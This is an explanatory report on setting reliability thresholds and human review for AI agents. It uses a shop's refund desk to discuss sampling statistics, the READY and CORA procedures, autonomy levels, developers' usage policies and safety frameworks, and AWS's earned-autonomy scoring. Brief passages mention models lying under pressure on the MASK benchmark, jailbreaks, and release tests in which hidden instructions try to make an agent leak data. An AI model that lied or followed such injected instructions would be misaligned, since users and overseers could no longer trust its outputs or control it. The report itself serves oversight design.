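An owner who runs each of 20 sample returns 15 times can't count the results as 300 cases. Agent A, for example, always failed on returns with a discount code. If none of the 20 returns has one, all 300 runs will succeed, and the owner will learn nothing about discounted returns.

Most agents are less extreme, and statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If each task has m runs and the correlation between results on the same task is ρ, then n runs are worth roughly

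n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured these correlations in several collections of agent runs. One collection had 520 runs on 13 command-line tasks, with a correlation of 0.43, and was worth about 30 independent runs. Another had 1,280 runs on 84 customer-service and similar tool-use tasks and was worth about 257. With a correlation of 0.43, the owner's 300 runs would be worth about 43 cases, and a clean record would support a success rate of about 93% instead of 99%.

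Gan and colleagues studied the related question of how many runs an automatic judge could grade without a person. They tested a standard method that treats runs as independent. On one collection with 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.80, the method allowed automatic grading for 98% of runs, with an error limit of 20%. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 32 tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples, well above the 5% maximum the method is meant to guarantee. The method did not fail in their simulations, where they knew the true error rate, so the evidence against it comes mainly from this one collection.

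The researchers' own method, TaskBoot, resamples whole tasks together with all their runs. Where a usable judge existed, TaskBoot allowed it to grade 30% to 84% of runs, while stricter methods with exact guarantees allowed almost none. TaskBoot's guarantee is only approximate when there are few tasks, and the researchers concluded that 13 tasks could not support any certificate.

Chatrath and colleagues follow the same principle and keep all runs of a case together. They also group cases that share a patient, a customer or a site, since an agent that misreads one customer's unusual account may get all of that customer's requests wrong. For a success-rate test, 300 different returns run once each are much better than 20 returns run 15 times each, though measuring consistency still requires repeated runs.

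### When the agent or its work changes

A test result applies to one version of an agent and one mix of tasks. When the developer updates the model, the old result no longer applies to the agent the shop is using. The new version may well be better on average but fail on a kind of return the old one handled.

Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by how much work they require. If the organization changes only its target or its estimate of review costs, it can recalculate from the existing records. If it changes what counts as a success, it can regrade the old runs, provided they contain the necessary information. But if the model, its tools, its instructions or the incoming tasks change materially, it has to run the tests again. For a shop that pays $2 per check, a new 299-case test costs about $600, and a 2,995-case test about $6,000.

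An agent's success rate can fall even if the agent doesn't change, because the mix of incoming tasks can. Suppose 5% of returns involve a discount code, and the agent succeeds on 70% of these and 99.5% of the others. Its overall rate is 98%. If a sale raises the share of returns with a discount code to 30%, the overall rate drops to about 91%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) deals with this by modelling how often each class of situation occurs in use. (An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is approved to operate.) If the test cases have a different mix, testers re-weight the result for each class by its expected frequency. The owner could have predicted the 91% this way before the sale if the test had included enough discounted returns to estimate the 70%. Re-weighting can't help with a class that was missing from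 the test, such as returns from a country where the shop has just started selling.

It therefore helps to write down exactly what a test result covers. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on automated control of industrial processes such as papermaking, proposes a "deployment contract" that states the conditions of use, the tolerated failure rate, the confidence level and a fallback. The shop's contract might cover refunds of up to $30 on domestic orders, require 95% confidence that at most 1% are wrong, and send everything else to an employee.

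### How READY qualifies an agent and its reviewers

The test sizes above apply to an agent that acts alone on every case. READY, a procedure that Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI published in September 2026, covers an agent that sends some cases to people. Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies adopt such procedures, but the statistics are conventional and anyone can check them.

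READY starts with a definition of success for the work in question. In the paper's clinical audit, an agent answers a question about a patient's record with yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and it succeeds if its verdict matches the reference answer. The agent also reports its confidence as a percentage. An escalation threshold then divides the cases: the organization accepts answers at or above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a reviewer. If c is the share of cases it accepts, a is the success rate on those, and a_h is the success rate on the cases that people review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

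R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

The researchers randomly split their 750 cases in half and used the first 375 to choose each agent's threshold. They picked the threshold that needed the least review among those where R exceeded the target by at least five percentage points. This margin compensates for a selection effect, since searching many thresholds for one that just reaches the target tends to find one that did well on those particular cases by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with the margin went on to qualify, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

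They then froze the policy and applied it to the other 375 cases. To qualify at this stage, R must reach the target even when it is calculated with the 95% lower confidence bound for a instead of a itself. An organization that fails may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

For example, at a target of 76%, Claude Sonnet 5's policy accepted 264 of the 375 answers, or 70.4%, and about 84% of these were right. The researchers assumed a_h = 0.9, so R = 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 85.6%. Using the lower bound for a, about 79.5%, reduces R to 82.6%, which is still well above the target.

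The last step is to find the lowest a_h at which the policy would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5. The organization can then measure its reviewers and compare the result with this break-even value.

### What the clinical audit found

The study covered 16 agent systems. The table gives the results for four of them at the 76% target.

| System | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success rate that suffices |
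|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 90% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5, despite nearly the same accuracy, because its confidence predicted its errors less well. The gap depends on the target. At an 80% target, Sonnet 5 needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%. At 71%, they needed almost the same amount, and GPT-5.4 failed to qualify.

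Chatrath and colleagues point out that comparing models at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target, so the one applied was far stricter than necessary.

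GLM-5.2 was the only system that failed at 76%. Its estimate was just above the target, but it accepted 89% of its answers without review, and the lower bound for those answers was too low. Better reviewers couldn't have changed the result, because they would have seen only the remaining 10.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because its policy sent every case to a person. It used just five different confidence values, and none of them separated its good answers from its bad ones well enough. The other 14 systems that qualified did some of the work alone.

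These results depend on the reviewers, but the study had no actual reviewers and assumed a 90% success rate for them. That is more cautious than is common. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), for example, assumes the human expert makes no errors and leaves human mistakes to later work. The assumed rate also limits reliability to 90%, because no agent's accepted answers were right more often than that. When the researchers lowered the rate to 80%, the share of cases sent to review, averaged over the range of targets, rose from 53% to 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

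The paper's figures give a rough idea of how hard it is to reach 90%. Sonnet 5 was right on about 55% of the cases that its policy sent to review. To raise that to 90%, reviewers would have to catch about 78% of its errors without making any correct answers wrong. Reviewers who caught 13.6% would reach only 61%, below the 67.7% that the policy needs. Clinicians who examine a record themselves may do much better than people who approve an agent's actions one after another, but the study can't show whether they do.

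The results also depend on the definition of success. In 21.9% of runs, the agent had a disqualifying fault in its procedure, sometimes despite a correct verdict. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, the average share sent to review rose to 69.8%, and two more Gemini models had to send everything to a person. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 narrowed to 41.6% against 46.9%. (Chatrath and colleagues write that neither of the two could be deployed under this definition, but their table lists both as qualifying.)

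READY has so far had one trial, on past cases from a single kind of work, with a target far below what the shop needs for refunds. The held-out half was too small to show that an agent met a much higher target. Even if an agent had acted alone on all 375 cases and made no errors, the lower bound on its success rate would have been 99.2%. Showing that it met a threshold of 99.9% would take a test eight times as large, again with no errors.

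### Limits on errors case by case

READY belongs to a line of research called selective prediction, in which a model handles only the cases it is likely to get right. Several recent papers on agents set the threshold with conformal methods, which use past cases with known outcomes to limit errors on new ones.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply this to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or text entry before it happens, and the phone carries out only the actions whose risk score is at or below a threshold. The user chooses a harm budget α, such as 1%. Given n past actions, the method picks the highest threshold for which

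(number of harmful actions it would have let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With a harm budget of 1%, CORA needs at least 99 past actions to set its threshold, while showing 99% success at 95% confidence takes 299 cases. CORA needs fewer because it only guarantees that the harm rate stays within the budget on average over the sets of past actions a tester might have drawn. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient.

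Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a 1% budget means that the harmful actions the phone carries out average no more than 1% of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the phone blocks. They describe this as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But if the phone carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it carries out could be harmful. The budget also applies to single actions, not whole tasks, so an agent that proposes 20 actions per task could do something harmful in up to one task in five and stay within the budget.

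*LEC* (2025) limits the error rate among accepted answers, which for a shop could be the share of unreviewed refunds that are wrong. It criticizes methods based on confidence bounds, like the one in READY, as often too conservative. *LEC* limits the expected error rate instead, so it can accept more answers from the same data. A company that tests once and then relies on the result for months may still prefer the conservative bound, because it has no other tests to average out an unlucky one.

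These guarantees generally assume that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A sale or a model update breaks that assumption. CORA partly compensates by giving more weight to past actions from the apps people now use most.

Khosravi and Huo's *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presents a method for models that an organization keeps training while using them. The method continuously runs a statistical test for each confidence threshold, and the model acts alone only when its confidence is above a threshold that currently passes. They prove that the error rate among the cases it acts on stays within the allowed rate plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate, provided that errors become rarer as confidence rises. The method is meant for tasks with answers that software can verify. Refunds are harder, because the shop may not learn of a wrong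 one until weeks later, or may never learn of it if an overpaid customer says nothing.

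## How are tasks sorted, and which do developers reserve for humans?

An owner who tests an agent on refunds has already decided to treat refunds as one kind of task and to let the agent handle them alone if it passes. Companies sort tasks by some mix of six criteria: subject area (such as medicine or credit), type of action (reading, writing, deleting or paying), whether anyone can undo the action, how much is at stake, how soon someone would notice an error, and the conditions in which the agent works.

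### The refund desk by six criteria

| Criterion | Looking up an order | Paying a $20 refund | Changing bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject area | Retail | Retail | Retail, arguably finance |
| Type of action | Read | Pay | Write |
| Reversibility | None, if a stranger sees the order | Possible, if the customer pays it back | Easy, until the next refund goes out |
| Value at stake | Nothing directly | $20 | Nothing directly |
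| Time to notice an error | Perhaps never | The next morning | When a customer complains |
| Operating conditions | Matter little | Matter during a sale | Matter if the caller is a thief |

The criteria rank the three tasks differently. Looking up an order is the safest by type of action, because it changes nothing, but it may be the least safe by reversibility, because nobody can take back a home address the agent has given to a stranger. Changing bank details looks as safe as a look-up when judged by value at stake, because no money moves.

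Scoring the tasks doesn't settle which ones to reserve for humans, because different tasks can get the same score. Suppose the owner rates each task from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on the first five criteria. A $20 refund might get 1 for subject area, 3 for type of action, 2 for reversibility, 1 for value and 1 for time to notice. A change of bank details might get 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3, in the same order. Both average 1.6, so a rule based on the average would let the agent do both tasks on its own or neither. So would a rule based on the worst rating, which is 3 for both.

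The scores miss how the criteria interact. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the error in time. Any employee can restore a customer's old bank details in a minute, but that won't recover a refund already sent to somebody else. It is more useful to ask how much permanent damage an error will have done before anyone notices it. For a small refund the answer is $20, and for bank details it is every refund the customer was due in the meantime. (An agent that repeats the same mistake all night could still lose far more than $20 by morning, so a cap on the daily total is useful too.)

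Tasks can differ only in their operating conditions. For example, an agent may be reliable on returns without a discount code but not on returns with one, yet both are the same task under the other five criteria.

### Scales of autonomy

Another way to classify agents is by how much they leave for the user to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry also has a scale for driving automation, SAE J3016. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role.

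| Level | The user's role | How they share the work | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | An employee tells the agent which order to look up |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | An employee and the agent share a queue of returns |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks whether a worn coat counts as damaged |
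| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only if it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval | The agent pays small refunds and asks about large ones |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only monitor the agent or switch it off | The agent pays every refund, and an employee reads the log |

Morris and colleagues had already published a scale that names levels after the AI's role, and *Defining AI Agents* covers both scales. They are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of the older scale and to the user at level 3 of the newer one.

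These levels describe how a user and an agent divide the work, but someone still has to decide which level each task belongs at. The shop's agent could be at level 5 for look-ups and level 4 for refunds, and it has no level for bank details because it isn't allowed to change them. Commercial products also mix levels. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted at MIT, rates OpenAI's browsing agent at levels 2 to 4. The user can take over the agent's work and must be involved when it checks out a shopping cart. At other points, the agent may ask for feedback and sometimes continue if it gets none.

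Reliability thresholds and restricted domains would fit best at level 4 of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where the agent does some things alone and asks about others. The user can specify in advance when the agent must ask. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how to stop users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals.

Later descriptions of level 4 also differ on when the agent should stop. In *Defining AI Agents*, it stops when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve on its own, while in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, it stops in specified risky situations. The original definition includes both conditions. A company that adopted only the first could miss serious errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, because the agent usually meets no obstacle before making them.

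The TrustX framework calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That is sensible when two agents do the same job, but it would work poorly across different jobs, because a level 5 agent that checks delivery dates needs less control than a level 4 agent that moves money.

### What the developers' policies require

Developers reserve some tasks for people through usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they use a model. OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, then relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2024) reported that all ten developers it covered published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules.

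Six large companies now restrict automated decisions about people. The rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and similar documents from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (2025), and SpaceXSI (2026), which published an earlier version as xAI (2025).

| Developer and date | What needs a person | Examples of outright bans | Whom the rules bind |
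|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | High-stakes actions in areas such as credit, employment, medicine and law | Predicting crime from profiling alone | Anyone using its services |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas | Making or suggesting criminal-justice decisions | Individuals, businesses and the businesses' own users |
| Google, December 2024 | Decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as employment and housing | Tracking people without their consent | Users of products that refer to the policy |
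| Microsoft, April 2025 | Decisions and actions with serious consequences for a person | Predicting crime from profiling alone | Business customers and their users |
| AWS, January 2025 | Decisions that affect rights, health or safety | Unlawful tracking | Customers, who share responsibility with their end users |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | No separate category | High-stakes automated decisions, such as those on credit or medical care | Consumers, developers and businesses |

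SpaceXSI's rule looks the strictest because it has no exception for human review. But the word "automated" may already exclude decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. The rule also appears in a list of ways to break the law, so a company could argue that it covers only unlawful decisions.

Meta's position is harder to establish. According to Somantix Ledger, an unofficial tracker of companies' terms, Meta prohibits users of its AI from asking for medical, financial or legal advice. Such a rule would restrict users' requests without establishing what an agent may do on its own.

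All six policies in the table apply to customers and users. The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude could have to answer for its users' behavior. Developers state limits on their own conduct in other documents. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI promises not to support high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the company's own "sensitive use" category, which includes any project that might directly lead to someone being denied housing, credit or healthcare.

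### What the person has to do

The companies require different kinds of human involvement. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the AI's recommendation "meaningfully" before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and relevant training or experience, as well as a license if the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. OpenAI requires "human review" but doesn't specify when it must happen or who is qualified to do it. Google requires "human supervision", and Microsoft and AWS require "appropriate human oversight".

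Suppose a bank's agent refuses loans all week and a manager reads the refusals on Friday. The bank would break Anthropic's rule because every refusal took effect before the manager read it, even though the bank could claim to be supervising the agent. Under the definitions used in this report, only Anthropic clearly prohibits unsupervised action in the areas it lists.

Anthropic permits Claude to control a vehicle or robot without approval for each movement if a qualified person can watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed and force. With these safeguards, Claude could steer a forklift through a warehouse while someone stands by to stop it, but it couldn't reject a rental application until a person had reviewed the case. The difference makes sense because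 nobody could approve each turn of the wheel in time, while an applicant can usually wait a day.

### Whom an error would hurt

Some of these policies also depend on whom a decision would hurt, a factor missing from the shop's six criteria. Google's rule covers only decisions with a detrimental effect on someone's rights. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions that are wholly favorable to the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A reduced payment doesn't count as wholly favorable, so an insurer's agent could pay a $40,000 claim in full alone but would need a qualified person's review to cut a $40 claim to $30.

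The shop's $30 cap, by contrast, protects the shop from paying too much but doesn't limit which refunds the agent can refuse. An insurer that applied both rules would let its agent pay small claims in full and send everything else to a person. The shop is free to choose its rules, because ordinary retail refunds don't fall into any of Anthropic's 11 areas. But an owner who wants to treat customers fairly should measure wrong refusals separately, since they cost the shop nothing at first and a cap on payments won't catch them.

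### How the wording changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), updated that October, prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". In the version published in October 2026, effective November 20, OpenAI replaced "decisions" with "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's interests. This change is important for agents that carry out a user's decision. If a user decides to apply for a visa and an agent fills in and submits the form, the agent has clearly automated a submission, whereas it was debatable whether it had automated a decision.

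OpenAI also narrowed its rule on professional advice. According to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, the 2025 version prohibited tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The 2026 version applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. The clause no longer seems to cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

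Anthropic, by contrast, has expanded its high-risk requirements. It introduced them in 2024, in *Updating our Usage Policy*, for uses that affect matters such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In 2025, *Usage Policy Update* limited them to outputs that consumers see, which exempted dealings between businesses. The policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 removes that limit and applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. An employer that ranked job applicants internally might have claimed the 2025 exemption, but the new policy explicitly lists ranking candidates. The rules for physical machines are also new, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*.

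### No exception for a good record

None of the six policies has an exception that depends on measured performance. Under Anthropic's rule, an agent that judges mortgage applications correctly 99.99% of the time needs the same review as one that is right 70% of the time. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, and says it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. A success rate might count as evidence of good safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't mention one. Google may make exceptions if the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

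Microsoft and AWS come closest to considering performance, since both require customers to test their systems, but neither sets a pass mark. Customers also have some latitude in deciding what oversight is "appropriate". A company with excellent test results could argue that checking one decision in fifty is appropriate, and it would then be setting its own reliability threshold.

Anthropic's exemption for fixed rules doesn't depend on accuracy either. A company needs no review where Claude applies a fixed formula without judging the individual case. A formula that gives one family in ten the wrong benefit would therefore be exempt, but a careful judgment about the same families would need review even if it were usually correct.

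The purpose of the review determines whether it is a mistake to ignore performance. If the purpose is only to catch errors, a company that can show its agent makes fewer errors than its reviewers has a strong case for an exception. But Anthropic also wants a qualified person to remain accountable for the decision, which no success rate can provide. Someone refused a mortgage may reasonably want a person who can explain the refusal and reverse it, even if the agent is nearly always right.

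### Two hard cases

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to get her deposit back from her landlord, and the agent drafts and sends a letter that cites the law and sets a deadline. Anthropic's list includes preparing legal documents for someone to sign or file, but it exempts internal drafting and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. If a law firm runs the agent, it meets the review requirement by having a qualified lawyer review the letter before it is sent.

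It is less clear what happens if the tenant runs the agent herself. She decided to ask for the money, but not which law to cite or whether to admit that she stained the carpet. Her own approval may not be enough, because most tenants lack the training or experience to evaluate a legal letter. However, the requirements apply to people who use Claude to provide a recommendation, and she could say that she is only receiving one.

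OpenAI's rule is easier to apply here. Sending the letter materially affects the tenant's legal rights, so a person has to review it, but the rule doesn't require that person to be a lawyer. She can comply by reading the letter before it goes out. Sorting by type of action suggests a simple design for this case, in which the agent may draft anything but has no permission to send.

In the second case, an employer's agent reads 500 job applications, enters each applicant's years of experience in a spreadsheet, and emails a rejection to everyone with fewer than three years. Anthropic's policy lists rejecting candidates as high-risk, although each step alone looks exempt because the agent first summarizes documents and then applies a fixed rule. The exemption probably doesn't apply, because the agent has to judge whether an unpaid internship or a year of part-time work counts as experience. Someone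 who examined only the spreadsheet and the emails would miss that judgment.

Outright bans make such cases harder. Anthropic prohibits even suggesting a decision on a prisoner's early release, and its exemption for fixed rules applies only to the high-risk requirements, not to this ban. Suppose an agent counts the days since each prisoner last broke a rule. The count is harmless arithmetic, but it is effectively a recommendation if a parole board releases everyone above a certain number. Anthropic does allow courts and police to use Claude for legal research and analysis, so the count is arguably permitted. The agent may have no way to know how the board uses its figures, and a software check that examined one action at a time wouldn't detect it either.

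### Broad lists or judgment in context

The main argument for a broad list is that people can apply it consistently. An auditor can take 100 rejected rental applications and check whether each records a reviewer's name and a review time earlier than the rejection. A model developer also knows little about its customers' circumstances. The same request to rank five résumés could come from an employer or from a student doing an exercise. Rules that depend on context also require someone to judge that context. A customer who saves money by rating a task as low-risk has an incentive to do so, and a model that rates tasks automatically will sometimes be wrong.

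However, a list sorted by subject area can cover trivial actions and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's employment category includes changing a worker's shifts, so an agent that moves a shift by 15 minutes because a delivery is late appears to need a qualified reviewer. An agent that deletes a company's product catalog doesn't, because it makes no recommendation about an individual. Microsoft does cover the deletion, because it requires customers to have adequate means to monitor and intervene in autonomous systems, especially for irreversible actions that may result in harm. But auditors could easily disagree about which means are adequate.

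A company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by treating the list as a minimum and using context only to add restrictions. Nobody could exempt a listed task by arguing that it is harmless this time. The trivial shift change would still need review, unless the company had written a narrow exemption in advance, such as for changes of under half an hour that the worker has accepted. At the refund desk, changes to bank details would always go to an employee. A $20 refund would also go to an employee if the customer's address had changed the day before, even if the agent had qualified to pay such refunds alone.

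## Do the industry's published frameworks commit to a success rate?

Usage policies reserve some tasks for people, however well an agent performs. For other tasks, such as ordinary refunds, developers and industry bodies have mostly told companies to decide for themselves how reliable an agent should be. The few numbers they have published either limit something other than an agent's mistakes at work or are examples for customers to adapt.

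### What OpenAI advised in 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote for OpenAI in December 2023, proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. The first is to evaluate whether an agent suits the task. The company deploying the agent, or the user, should thoroughly assess whether it works reliably in the conditions it is likely to meet. If little is at stake, it may be enough for the interface to give users realistic expectations. The paper sets no success rate for either case.

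They did suggest testing each part of the work separately, because rare errors compound over a long task. One company that built an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If a job has too many parts to test, a company could start with high-risk actions such as financial transactions. But an agent that does each part well may still fail to combine them, so the researchers saw few better options than testing the whole job in conditions as close as possible to real use. The shop would have to test whether the agent can work out a partial refund, and also run complete returns, from the customer's message to the payment.

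Shavit and colleagues left open what counts as "sufficient" evaluation and how a company should decide which actions need approval "as a function of a model's empirical reliability on that task". An answer to the second question would be a reliability threshold. They also asked whether some actions, such as forming a contract, should always need the user's approval. They recommended relying more on other protections, such as human approval for high-stakes actions, until testing improved.

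The paper was guidance, and it described its practices as building blocks for standards that society had yet to agree on. Neither it nor OpenAI's later handbook for builders commits to a success rate.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers make firmer promises in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that contain capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are meant to keep risks from powerful models, such as help with weapons, at an acceptable level. An agent that gets one refund in five wrong could satisfy such a policy, because refund errors don't create that kind of risk. Some developers have replaced their policies since METR's comparison, so a newer version could include a success rate, though the purpose of these policies doesn't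 require one.

OpenAI now has two published frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes for the public how the company handles systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. A shop has little reason to expect either document to set a required success rate for an agent that handles refunds.

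### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI, whose usage policy now appears under the name SpaceXSI, did put numbers in its framework. In a February draft, xAI (2025) used a placeholder of "X%", with 15% as an example, as the threshold on a test of practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test. In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two actual limits as conditions for releasing a model:

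- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.
- The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal test of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.

Neither limit concerns how well a model does its job. MASK is meant to separate honesty from accuracy, so an agent that got every refund wrong but believed its answers would not count as dishonest. The other test covers requests that a model should refuse. An agent that refused every request would answer no restricted queries and presumably tell no lies, so it would meet both limits with a success rate of zero.

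The limits are also weak. An article on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls them "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. A model could lie in 49 of 100 MASK tests and still qualify. The article also points out that xAI didn't specify whether the one-in-20 limit applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Even without a jailbreak, a user can keep rephrasing a question. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

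When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming agents, it said that the model's MASK results didn't "pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The article objected that xAI's limit had no exception for particular uses. The exchange implies that the model had failed to meet the limit. Even a poor number can be useful, since an outsider could hold xAI to its limit only because the limit was specific.

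xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed in December, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30, 2026. In the 2026 version, xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the systemic risks "acceptable". It considers the probability and scale of harm, its safeguards, a safety margin and the results of expert testing, and then makes an overall judgment. The section on accepting risks contains neither of the 2025 limits. A judgment of this kind can take in evidence that a single benchmark misses, but a critic would find it much harder to show that xAI had broken its rule.

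### AWS's score for earned autonomy

Several organizations have proposed schemes in which an agent gains autonomy by performing well, and these are much closer to what the shop needs. The most detailed is AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud. Software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score and efficiency 15%. Safety, consistency and compliance (such as reasoning before acting) make up 20% each.

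The score determines which of four tiers the agent belongs to. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, even if it did well in testing. To move up, it has to keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier's range for the whole 50-action window. It moves down if its score falls to the bottom of its current tier's range.

An agent whose safety score falls below a separate floor loses autonomy immediately, so high marks elsewhere can't make up for dangerous behavior. AWS doesn't give a value for this floor. Accuracy has no floor, and the last two columns of the table show the lowest accuracy at which an agent could enter and keep each tier if it had perfect marks on everything else.

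| Tier | Score | What the agent may do | Accuracy to enter | Accuracy to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list | None | None |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write, with human approval of high-risk actions | 0% | 0% |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 4% | 0% |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with review only afterwards | 84% | 64% |

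An agent with perfect marks on the other four measures has 75 points. It needs 96 to enter the top tier, so it has to earn 21 of the 25 points for accuracy, or 84%. It could therefore get eight of its last 50 actions wrong and still gain full access. It could then get up to about 18 wrong before losing that access.

A real agent with that record would probably lose points elsewhere. AWS lowers the maximum safety score when people reject an agent's proposals, and a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70. If employees caught and rejected every wrong action, the agent would need an accuracy of about 91% to enter the top tier. But an agent in the Trusted tier sends people only its anomalies, so they could miss a wrong refund that looks normal.

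AWS offers the weights and tiers as a "starting template", and they don't commit AWS to anything. An owner who adopts the template could fix its main weakness by setting a separate minimum for accuracy, equal to the success rate the shop requires for refunds.

### How little 50 actions can prove

Even a perfect record over 50 actions is weak evidence. If the actions are independent, 50 successes without a failure support a success rate of only about 94% at 95% confidence. (AWS may mean that 50 successive scores must all be high enough, in which case the evidence covers 99 actions and a clean record supports about 97%.)

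The agent also gets many chances, because the window moves forward with each action. An agent that makes an error in 5% of its actions has only an 8% chance of getting any particular 50 right, but it will get 50 in a row right after about 240 actions on average. A shop with 10,000 requests a month would reach 240 in less than a day.

Fifty actions may also cover far fewer than 50 refunds. AWS scores every tool call the agent makes, such as looking up an order or checking a delivery date. If each refund takes ten calls, the window covers five refunds, and five correct refunds support a success rate of only about 55%. An agent on probation can also only read data, so 50 perfect look-ups don't show whether it can work out a refund. AWS partly addresses this by requiring human approval for high-risk actions in the next tier, where the shop could start collecting evidence about refunds.

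A short window is much better for deciding when to take autonomy away. Suppose a faulty update lowers an agent's success rate from 99% to 80%. After 50 more actions, an average over the last 50 will be about 80%, while an average over the last 2,995 will still be close to 98.7%. An owner could use a long record of completed refunds to promote an agent and a short one to demote it.

AWS has a stricter rule for new versions of an agent. Before release, each version goes through tests that include attacks, such as hidden instructions to leak data, and a single unauthorized tool call during an attack blocks the release. The required rate of authorized behavior during attacks is therefore 100%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attacks, which AWS doesn't specify. If there were 20, passing all of them would support a rate of only about 86%, even for attacks like the ones in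 the test.

### Playbooks and certificates

In AWS's scheme, software decides when an agent gets more authority. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, leaves that decision to named people. Under the playbook, a company keeps a written authorization for each use of an agent, listing what the agent may do alone, what it may do under certain conditions and what it may never do. The authorization also records the evidence the agent must produce before it gets more authority.

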